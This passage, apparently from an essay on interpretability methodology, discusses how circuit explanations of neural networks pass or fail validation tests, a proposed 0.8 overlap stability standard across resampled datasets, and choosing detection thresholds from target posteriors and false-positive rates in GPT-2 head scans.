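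McCann says so. The explanation passed a second test for the same reason, and a third because it was built from the model's own weights. It failed the only demanding test, which measured how closely the model's outputs matched those of the proposed algorithm. The mismatch was 1.74 times the permitted maximum. When McCann applied the explanation to copies of the network trained from different starting points, it could fail the tests, and did.

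Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. This standard would expose circuits that depend on a few prompts. But a systematic error can also recur across resamples, so the standard is more useful for rejecting circuits than for confirming them.

A threshold should therefore be set early and have a known false-positive rate. Researchers can choose it by working backwards from the posterior that readers want. After a hit in the GPT-2 scan, reaching a posterior of 0.95 takes a further likelihood ratio of about 5.4 for a head and 107 for a pair. If the follow-up test has a detection rate of 0.8, its false-positive rate can be at most about 15% for a head and 0.75% for a pair. Researchers could set the threshold to meet that limit on networks that lack the mechanism, then run the test on new prompts with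 a different kind of intervention so that it doesn't just repeat the scan's mistakes.
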